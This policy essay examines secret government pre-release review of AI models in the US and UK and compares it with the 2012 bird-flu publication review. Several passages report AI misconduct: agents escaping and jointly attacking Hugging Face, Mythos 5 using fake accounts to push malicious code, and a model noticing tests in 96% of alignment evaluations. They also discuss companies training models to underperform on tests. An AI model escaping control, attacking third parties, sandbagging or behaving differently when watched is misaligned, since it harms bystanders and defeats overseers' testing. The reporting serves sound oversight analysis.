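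On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. Sam Altman announced this as "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

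OpenAI agreed to the delay, so the review was still formally voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers that consent nearly meaningless because OpenAI had seen the government force a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. It is hard to know how much that influenced OpenAI, but ignoring it would have been reckless.

METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 that June, even though OpenAI had the right to approve publication. The government could have explained its request without anyone's approval, but it gave the public no comparable account of why the model's release should be delayed.

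### A framework for companies' eyes only

The agencies finished the framework by their early-August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The Next Web quoted an unnamed White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

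OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that officials went through the framework with a group of companies on 4 August, and that those present agreed to it. Companies that were not invited did not know what it contained.

Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government must store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* adds that companies submit closed models, which they don't offer for download, and that the framework does not restrict open models once they are released. None of this would help an attacker much. A critic might have demanded secure storage and access logs, so publishing those pages would probably have helped the administration.

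In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which favours small government, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. A company that comments on a draft can argue for terms that suit it without facing objections from smaller competitors who haven't seen them.

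### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It sought the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It asked the court to move quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the government would apply the secret rules several more times before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

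By mid-September the White House science office had released the first records, 132 pages nearly all covered by redactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they showed almost nothing except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce the key documents on 30 October. The office responded on behalf of all four agencies and enclosed an index describing what it was withholding. Protect Democracy posted the response and the index online. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review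 Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages.

| Withheld records | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, cited as the record of the legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
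| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The office wrote that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part that could be released.

The national security exemption is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. It protects only properly classified information, and the official had described the framework as unclassified. Some passages may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified the document later, which American rules allow in limited circumstances, but the government has given neither explanation.

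The privilege ground also looks weak for a finished document. The privilege exists mainly to let officials give frank advice before a decision, and American courts are generally reluctant to let agencies use it to hide rules they actually apply. The government had also shown this document to the companies it was dealing with. The privilege argument is stronger for the draft order, but withholding the draft leaves the public without the government's account of its legal authority. Just Security notes that the published order doesn't invoke any statute.

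The 28 withheld messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing trusted partners five weeks before the framework was complete. The government said it withheld the messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that AI companies propose some of their own customers and officials approve them, which makes it less likely that the White House simply picks its friends. But officials could still reject names, and an organisation that no AI company proposes may have no way to become a trusted partner.

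Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in early November, and none appears to have followed by early December. A judge in such a case can read the withheld records in private, and would then be a cleared reviewer who could order publication. That order could cover only the rules, because nobody has asked the court whether a model is safe. Protect Democracy's lawyers would have to argue about documents they had not seen. They would also have no equivalent of the security-cleared lawyers who represent excluded parties in closed British courts.

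### Why the government might need classified tests

The case for secrecy is unusually strong for tests of whether a model can break into computers. A good test needs realistic targets, and the most realistic is a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Publishing such a test would reveal the flaw to attackers. Publishing the results can also be dangerous. If officials announced that a model had broken into a certain make of industrial controller, criminals would know which equipment to target.

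Government testers also have knowledge that private evaluators lack. They may know which weaknesses foreign intelligence services are exploiting and where the government's own networks are fragile. They can build that knowledge into a classified test, but could not use it if they had to publish everything.

Secrecy may also make the measurements more accurate. A company that wants to avoid the review has a reason to score low. If it knew the tasks, it could train its model to do badly at them while leaving the underlying ability mostly intact.

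Supporters of the order emphasise the time it gives defenders. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the review as an "early look" at models that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help. If testers discover in those weeks that a model can break into hospital software, the supplier has a chance to fix the software before criminals get the model. Officials also wanted to avoid heavy regulation. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* describes Cairncross's approach as one without new rules. This approach has some merit when models change every few months, since a detailed regulation could be out of date before it took effect.

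These are good reasons to classify the tests and many of the results. They don't explain why the framework is secret.

### Secret methods and public rules

A government can keep its testing methods secret and still publish the rules it uses to make decisions. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should be classified. But De Mooy argues that secrecy should protect specific technical findings, not whether a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended.

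Export controls provide a precedent. For decades the American government has published thresholds for sensitive products, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A chip maker could look up the threshold and learn whether the rules covered its product without knowing what officials thought a foreign army would do with the chip.

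De Mooy would apply the same division to AI. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review and the criteria for trusted partners, which numbered roughly 100 by August. If a review passed the time limit, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons, and the company could appeal to a different authority. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and would promptly announce any restriction.

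The comparison with chips is imperfect because the length of an encryption key is a fixed number that anyone can check, while a model's hacking ability is an estimate that depends on the test. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing power used in training, which the EU uses for its threshold. De Mooy concedes that developers can stay just below such a threshold, or improve a model after training with little extra computing. An official could fairly reply that publishing a threshold encourages companies to design around it.

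That objection may justify hiding the exact score at which a model is covered. It would be a weaker reason to hide a general description, such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help", since a company can't easily design around that and still sell a model that is good at the same things. It doesn't justify hiding the length of a review or the route for an appeal, because neither would help anyone attack a computer network.

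Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. A list of the organisations with access to an unreleased model would help thieves find targets, some of which may be less well guarded than the developer. But the government could first publish the number of partners and the criteria for choosing them, then release the names after the model's general launch.

Even basic statistics would help outsiders. Suppose officials reviewed twenty models in one year, cleared eighteen within 30 days, and held the other two for three months. If both came from the same company, a journalist or a congressional committee would know to ask why. The explanation might be innocent, such as that the company's models were the best at hacking, but officials would have to give it.

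Protect Democracy offers a more recent example of what people can publish about dangerous capabilities. Within about six weeks of its agents escaping and attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on the incident, on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, released their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. They described how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

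The example suggests that testers could publish a good deal a month or two after a release, once suppliers have repaired the flaws. It doesn't show that they could publish their results before the release, because explaining a past attack is safer than publishing an unrepaired flaw. Publishing after the release would satisfy Gutmann and Thompson's condition that people get a later chance to challenge secret evidence.

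### Who could contest the June withdrawal

Anthropic was in the best position to object because it had received the directive, could examine its own models, and could negotiate with officials. A lawsuit would have been harder because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

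Anthropic has won against the government in court, but the ruling took about six months. In a separate conflict that began in February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. On 28 August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). At that pace, a ruling on the June withdrawal would have come in December, more than five months after the models were back.

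Negotiating was faster, but Anthropic was negotiating for itself. It wanted its models back and had little reason to press for a public account of the jailbreak or of what it had promised in return. If the danger was small, users lost two models unnecessarily. If it was serious, the department may have lifted the controls too early. Anthropic had an incentive to make only the first argument. People who might have wanted the models to stay offline longer had to rely on the department to represent them, and it did so in private.

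Anthropic's customers had fewer ways to challenge the decision than the company did. Some had built services on these models and then lost access to them. The government aimed the directive at foreign nationals, who lost access because of their citizenship. No customers got notice or a hearing, and they could complain only to Anthropic, which had not made the decision.

Congress can demand explanations, and its members can receive them in secret. In their letter of 3 August, the five senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what standards and legal authority the government would use to restrict a model, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked what notice a company would get and how it could offer evidence or appeal. The senators supported government action against dangerous models,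 but warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models.

These questions are close to the ones Pettit's conditions would suggest. But all five senators were Democrats in a Republican-controlled Senate, so they lacked the votes to compel an answer. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law that would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review, which would give later challengers a way to contest the restriction.

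Everyone else had to rely on the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy has used it with skill and persistence, but after three months it had received mostly redacted material. It was also still trying to find out what the rules are, and challenging a decision made under them would take several more steps.

### Political favour and retaliation

Critics fear that the administration could use the review to favor its allies and punish its opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or delaying a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics.

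Nobody has shown that any of these hypothetical examples happened. The critics' evidence is about the administration's behaviour elsewhere. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written by Allen (2026) for Protect Democracy, cites the administration's record of using regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment, and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The August ruling against the government lends some support to the charge of retaliation.

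The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not establish why the Commerce Department acted in June, because it was a separate matter run by a different department. A complaint from Amazon suggests that there was a real safety concern, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls within three weeks, which makes a vendetta less likely. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

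Favouritism may arise without an improper order. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Just Security quotes a law firm that urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. When the criteria are secret, a company that wants access has to guess what will please officials, and it has an obvious reason to avoid criticising the administration in public.

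The administration has said little in reply. The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which reported that outsiders did not know who would count as a trusted partner. After the June directive, a senior official defended the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." Formally, the administration answers that the framework is voluntary and the order creates no licence. But a voluntary scheme can still favour some companies over others, and officials who have treated everyone fairly can't prove it while the criteria and outcomes stay secret.

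## Britain's AI Security Institute as a government tester

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, often before release. It has kept publishing results since American officials told its US counterpart, CAISI, to stop. But no law gives AISI a right to see a model, and a company can end its access much as it could end METR's.

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, presents testing as a first step that would later inform regulation. The government funds the institute and appoints its leaders, and the institute's website places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, its interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, a former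 chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. These ties let the institute quickly reach people who could act on a warning, but they also mean that one of its senior staff was advising on policies that its findings might call into question.

In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill that would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers, according to Tech Monitor. Two years later the institute was still part of a department and had no power to compel access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting talented staff on lower salaries than companies pay. They also warn that its access is under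 threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

### Which agreements are public

Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a non-binding agreement in 2023 that allows partner governments to evaluate their models before release. Britain has since signed broader partnerships with some of the same companies. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, a public document from December 2025, promises British scientists priority access to some of the company's scientific tools and promises the institute closer cooperation on security. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement to share data and publish jointly.

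The detailed terms for testing unreleased models do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which version of a model a company has to hand over, how long the testers get with it, or whether the company can stop the institute from publishing. OpenAI's contract excerpts at least show whether the company can stop its private assessors from publishing. The British government may have negotiated better terms than those, but outsiders can't check.

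### Access from 2024 to 2026

The 2023 agreement produced little at first. In the spring of 2024, Google DeepMind was the only developer on the public record as having recently shared a model with an outside evaluator before release. It had apparently given the institute access to Gemini models. Google supplied safety-trained versions and did not let outside testers retrain them, which made it harder to find out what the models could do without that training.

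Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without giving it to the institute first. Google's first safety report on the model followed almost a month later and didn't mention outside testing. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The letter now lists 63 parliamentarians. One of them, Baroness Kidron, argued that voluntary promises work only if people can see the timeline and know who did the testing.

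Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. By then the public could already use the model and was exposed to any danger it posed. Google had labelled that version experimental, and a company could argue that outside tests are due before the full launch.

The institute must have known when it received Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the public learned the date from Google's answer to a journalist. In July a parliamentarian had asked the government to assess Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers, according to *Google* (2025), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record.

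Access then improved. Google gave the institute Gemini 3 before its release in late 2025. In July 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models before release from companies including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

Two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. It gave American testing organisations access beforehand, but not the institute. Drawing on the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was a first for an Anthropic model and that it raised fears of protectionism among American developers. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model for the time being, and that it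 was working with the US government to widen access.

That suggests that the institute depends on American officials as well as American companies. The Commerce Department had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, which may well have made the company cautious about sending a new model to a foreign government. Neither Anthropic nor the British government has fully explained the decision. The institute still had access to some American models. It tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time, and by the end of the year it was reporting on an unreleased version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2.

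### What the institute publishes and withholds

The institute publishes some results for the industry as a whole. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems. Testers had found a way around every system's safeguards, but the time they needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Pooled results like these show how fast the field is moving, but a hospital can't use them to find out which company's safeguards are weakest.

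AISI also publishes findings about named models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) judged that model a step up from earlier ones in simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI has reported a failure of its own as well. During its security tests in July, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) published an incident report and, in October, an analysis of why the model had behaved this way. It found that nobody was harmed but called the incident serious.

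Anthropic also analyzed the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they noticed they were in a test. Readers got two competing explanations of the same events, which a bare attestation would not have given them.

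The government is much less open about what the institute has been allowed to test. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on this because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The answer is close to a Glomar response, since it neither confirms nor denies that a test took place.

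The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows the problem with that policy. Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026) records that Narayan gave much the same reply when a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had assessed Grok for harms before its launch. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's analysis had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. But Dodds could not know whether there had been any analysis. Perhaps xAI never handed the model over, or the testers looked only for other dangers, or they found the problem and xAI ignored them. Each would call for a different remedy, and Parliament had no way to tell which was true.

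Secrecy about an unreleased model has an obvious commercial justification, because confirming a test could reveal a product the company hasn't announced. The justification is much weaker once the product is on sale. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning whether the institute had tested a chatbot that millions of people already use.

### The 96% finding

On 2 December 2026 the institute published results from testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This weakens any reviewer's results, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR had expected the same problem in Anthropic's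 tests of Opus 4.6.

A made-up example shows how much evidence testers could lose. Suppose they run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If it never suspected a test, they could say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. If they count only the 40 scenarios in which it did not raise the possibility of a test, they could say only that the rate is below about 7%. Discarding the other 960 is probably too strict, since a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it or acting differently. But the testers would need other evidence to know how many of them to keep.

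The institute's accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had predicted in May.

The finding was unwelcome to Anthropic, which relies partly on such tests to argue that its models are safe, and to the institute, whose own tests have the same weakness. The institute had earlier built a more realistic environment for its tests, so that models would be less likely to recognize them as tests. It published the finding three months after Anthropic had withheld a model from it, when it had good reason to fear losing access again.

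This is good evidence that a government tester can publish findings a company would not welcome. The evidence would be stronger if the terms of access were public, because readers can't tell whether Anthropic had a right to object or asked for any cuts. The finding may also have been fairly easy to publish, because Anthropic had already acknowledged in November that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models did. A finding that the company disputed, or that threatened a launch, would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

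### Dependence on companies and ministers

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary access as benefiting both sides, because governments learn about the risks and developers get help strengthening their systems. The government also says the testing changes models before release. In a March 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed a large number of vulnerabilities that the institute found.

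This argument has a lot of merit. A company that wants to fix its safeguards has good reason to show them to skilled testers, and its engineers will probably talk more freely to a collaborator than to an inspector who could fine them. Compulsion could also backfire, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a company that disliked a British testing law might launch later in Britain or not at all.

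But a company's interests and the public's coincide mainly when a flaw is cheap to fix. If the institute concluded that a model needed six more months of work, the company would lose money by acting on that conclusion, and it could avoid another such finding by not submitting its next model. The public also can't see most of the fixes that ministers cite, so outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws were or whether the company would have found them anyway.

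The government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with these companies. IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reports that the government announced the institute's new name in February 2025 as part of a plan that also included an agreement with Anthropic on using Claude in public services. The agreement with Google DeepMind covers both scientific benefits and safety cooperation, so a minister who receives a damaging report on a Gemini model has those benefits to lose as well as access to the next Gemini model. Joint research adds a more ordinary risk of capture, since the institute's scientists may be testing a company's model while writing papers with its staff.

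None of this proves that ministers have softened a finding. The clearest signs of pressure are in how they present the institute's work. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but added in the same sentence that "huge strides are being made". *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that when journalists asked about the model, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Tact may have been the quickest way to regain access, but the reply was odd for a government whose testers had just been left out.

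An institute independent of ministers could have described the exclusion in its own words, but it would still have needed Anthropic's permission to test the next model.

### If the institute judges a model unsafe

The institute can tell the company what it finds, warn ministers and publish what it is free to publish, but it cannot stop a release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that the institute thought might seriously help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that Britain regulates AI at the point of use, and pointed to a procurement law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts and to existing protections against chemical and biological incidents.

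Narayan did not name any power to block a release. Keeping a model out of government offices would not stop a terrorist from using it, and laws against biological attacks mostly help after someone has started to plan one. The company might well delay the launch voluntarily, since few executives would want to ignore such a warning from a government. But if it went ahead, the public might never learn that the institute had objected.

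Parliament has begun to press for more. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee with a Labour chair, lists several gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a "power to stop". Members of the public can't appeal against the institute's judgments, but they can take a concern to an MP, and a committee can take evidence from critics whom no company chose. By convention the government replies to such a report within about two months, so ministers should have to say early in 2027 whether they will give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release.

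## The closed expert review of bird flu research in 2011 and 2012

Outsiders have often seen reviewers of AI models disagree with companies, but have rarely seen them disagree with one another about the same secret evidence. In 2012 a panel of American experts disagreed among themselves about two unpublished papers on bird flu. The public eventually learned how the panel voted, each side's reasons, and why one member thought officials had steered the result.

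The papers dealt with H5N1, an influenza virus that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had studied how the virus might start to spread between mammals. The details might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but also help someone make one.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises on research that could be misused to cause harm, whether the papers should be published in full. The secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose the board's first 24 members (HHS, 2005). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, runs the board. NIH had also funded both studies, so it was organising a review of research for which it might share the blame.

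The case for secrecy was stronger here than in most of the AI examples. Anthropic made most of the redactions in its Opus 4.6 report for commercial reasons, whereas the board worried that someone might use the methods to start a pandemic.

### The first recommendation

Eight board members received the papers by courier on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined in. Over five and a half weeks, the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before.

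The advice was not binding. CTV News reports that the authors and journals reluctantly accepted it, provided someone set up a system to share the missing details with health authorities and other flu researchers.

On 31 January 2012, 22 members explained their reasons in the journal *Science*, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They considered the potential harm from full publication "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits. They still wanted the basic result published, to warn the world that such a virus might arise naturally. The article is a good example of a gist, because a critic who had never seen the papers could still dispute its reasoning, for instance by arguing that other scientists could easily guess the missing methods.

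However, neither the article nor NIH's December press statement mentioned a disagreement within the board, so readers had reason to think the members agreed on more than they did. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, told the Senate three months after the article appeared that the members had unanimously opposed full publication but had split over recommending redacted papers instead (Keim, 2012, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*). He did not explain what the minority had wanted.

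### The World Health Organization meeting

The World Health Organization (WHO) held its own closed meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. It invited 22 participants, who read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. According to the meeting's report, the group preferred full disclosure and agreed that redaction was not viable for these papers. Participants thought the results would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. They saw no practical way to get the details quickly to everyone who needed them while keeping them secret from others, and some doubted that redaction would stop a knowledgeable scientist from working out what was missing.

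The participants included Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from the two journals, and representatives of the institute that had funded the work. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that Keim and the institute's director, Anthony Fauci, did not support full publication. The written report doesn't name any dissenters, but a WHO official, Keiji Fukuda, identified them at a press briefing.

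Two groups of cleared reviewers had read the papers within a few months of each other and reached opposite conclusions. Their membership probably explains part of the difference. Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, told CIDRAP News that the large number of scientists at the Geneva meeting and WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples would weigh against restrictions. But the Geneva group also had new data and clarifications from the authors, and it met after officials had spent several weeks finding out how hard redaction would be.

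### The reversal in March

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. Members had two hours to read them in silence, then questioned the authors. They also heard unpublished information about the virus's spread in nature and a classified briefing from intelligence officials.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) gives the second vote as 18 to 6, perhaps because 18 members voted in all.

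The report also gives the minority's reasons, which makes it much more useful than a bare attestation. The two sides disagreed about both the danger and the benefits of Fouchier's paper, and outsiders were in a better position to judge the benefits.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | The majority's view | The minority's view | What an outsider could check at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | Apparently not | Yes, directly | Very little without the unpublished data |
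| Would it help officials track the virus? | It might, though this needed more research | Probably not soon, and it might distract them from more important changes | A good deal, from what was known about existing monitoring |
| Would withholding it harm international cooperation? | It could, if other countries thought the US was hiding health information | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing would come slowly | Some of it, though the intelligence assessment was secret |

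At a Senate hearing on 26 April, the benefits of this kind of research were debated by Anthony Fauci and Thomas Inglesby, an outsider to the review who directed a biosecurity research centre (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). Inglesby had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper but accepted that the decision was made. He argued that further research was unlikely to improve monitoring in the short term, because few laboratories analysed virus samples quickly enough and officials would cull infected poultry whatever changes they found. Fauci replied that the benefits of research often build up gradually. Any reader can judge these arguments, which also bear on how useful Fouchier's paper would be. On the danger, Inglesby could say only that no public evidence showed the virus would be milder in people.

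The two-to-one vote doesn't settle this either. It is some evidence, but the twelve members in the majority had read the same papers and heard the same briefings, so a misleading briefing could have misled many of them in the same way.

### The choice officials gave the board

In November the board had been able to recommend partial publication, but by the end of March officials had effectively ruled that out. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told members that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system of selective access quickly. Members then had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, as Maher also reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

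Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of the 18 members preferred controlled access, three preferred full publication and three preferred no publication. In a vote on all three options, controlled access would win easily. If officials removed that option and nine of its 12 supporters chose full publication as their second choice, full publication would win 12 to 6. Nobody has published the members' actual preferences, but the real vote could have turned out as it did even if few of them preferred full publication.

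The officials may well have been right to remove the option. The Geneva group had also concluded that nobody could build such a system in time, and *The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature*, had already asked who would decide which experts could see the details. Offering the board an unworkable choice would not have improved the review. But members had no time to test the legal advice, and a reader who saw only the vote might think that twelve experts considered full publication the best policy.

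### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April Osterholm sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official the board reported to, and copied the other members. Someone leaked the letter to the news departments of *Science* and *Nature*. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives a detailed account, though Osterholm's own research centre publishes CIDRAP News.

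Osterholm wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", but added that this did not imply a sinister motive. Officials had wanted a way out of a difficult situation more than a careful comparison of risks and benefits. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research, so the board's decision would affect them. No one who worked directly on monitoring or controlling the virus spoke about whether the data would help. Osterholm also called the classified briefing incomplete and "useless", partly because it ignored the risk of irresponsible researchers repeating the experiments without proper precautions.

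Patterson answered each point. *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that officials had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm. According to Patterson, a WHO official and an agriculture official had represented those who monitor and control the virus, and many members had called the briefing "thorough and helpful". Osterholm said he had recommended experts whom officials did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions. The published accounts don't resolve that contradiction.

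Two of the dissenters, David Relman and Susan Ehrlich, said the letter raised legitimate issues. At the Senate hearing, Keim agreed that there had been "a bias in the witness list", since the main speakers were the papers' authors and a collaborator who wanted the work published. But he did not think this had distorted the result, because scientists are used to questioning one another's work and had pressed Fouchier for more than two hours.

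That defence is fairly convincing for the scientific presentations, because members had the manuscripts and the training to find weak points. It doesn't work for the intelligence briefing. Keim testified that members had to take the assessment largely "on faith", because the supporting information was classified at a higher level than the briefing. He said the briefers suggested that publishing would add little risk and that withholding the papers would have serious political consequences, and that this greatly influenced members' decisions.

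Board members were therefore in much the same position as the public reading an attestation, because their clearance did not cover the evidence behind one of the most influential claims they heard. Fauci defended the briefing by saying he trusted the director of national intelligence. That trust may have been justified, but it gave the board no way to find an error. METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's assurances, though it could publish a summary of them.

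The people who convene a panel can influence its judgment without telling members how to vote. A fairer procedure might let dissenting members choose some of the speakers and have officials with no stake in the research run the meeting. Members also worried more directly about NIH's role as a funder. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board who depended on NIH grants, admitted he had thought about the possible consequences of voting against publication, but he favoured publishing both papers on their merits. Fauci called the idea that the institute would retaliate "preposterous".

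### What the leak added

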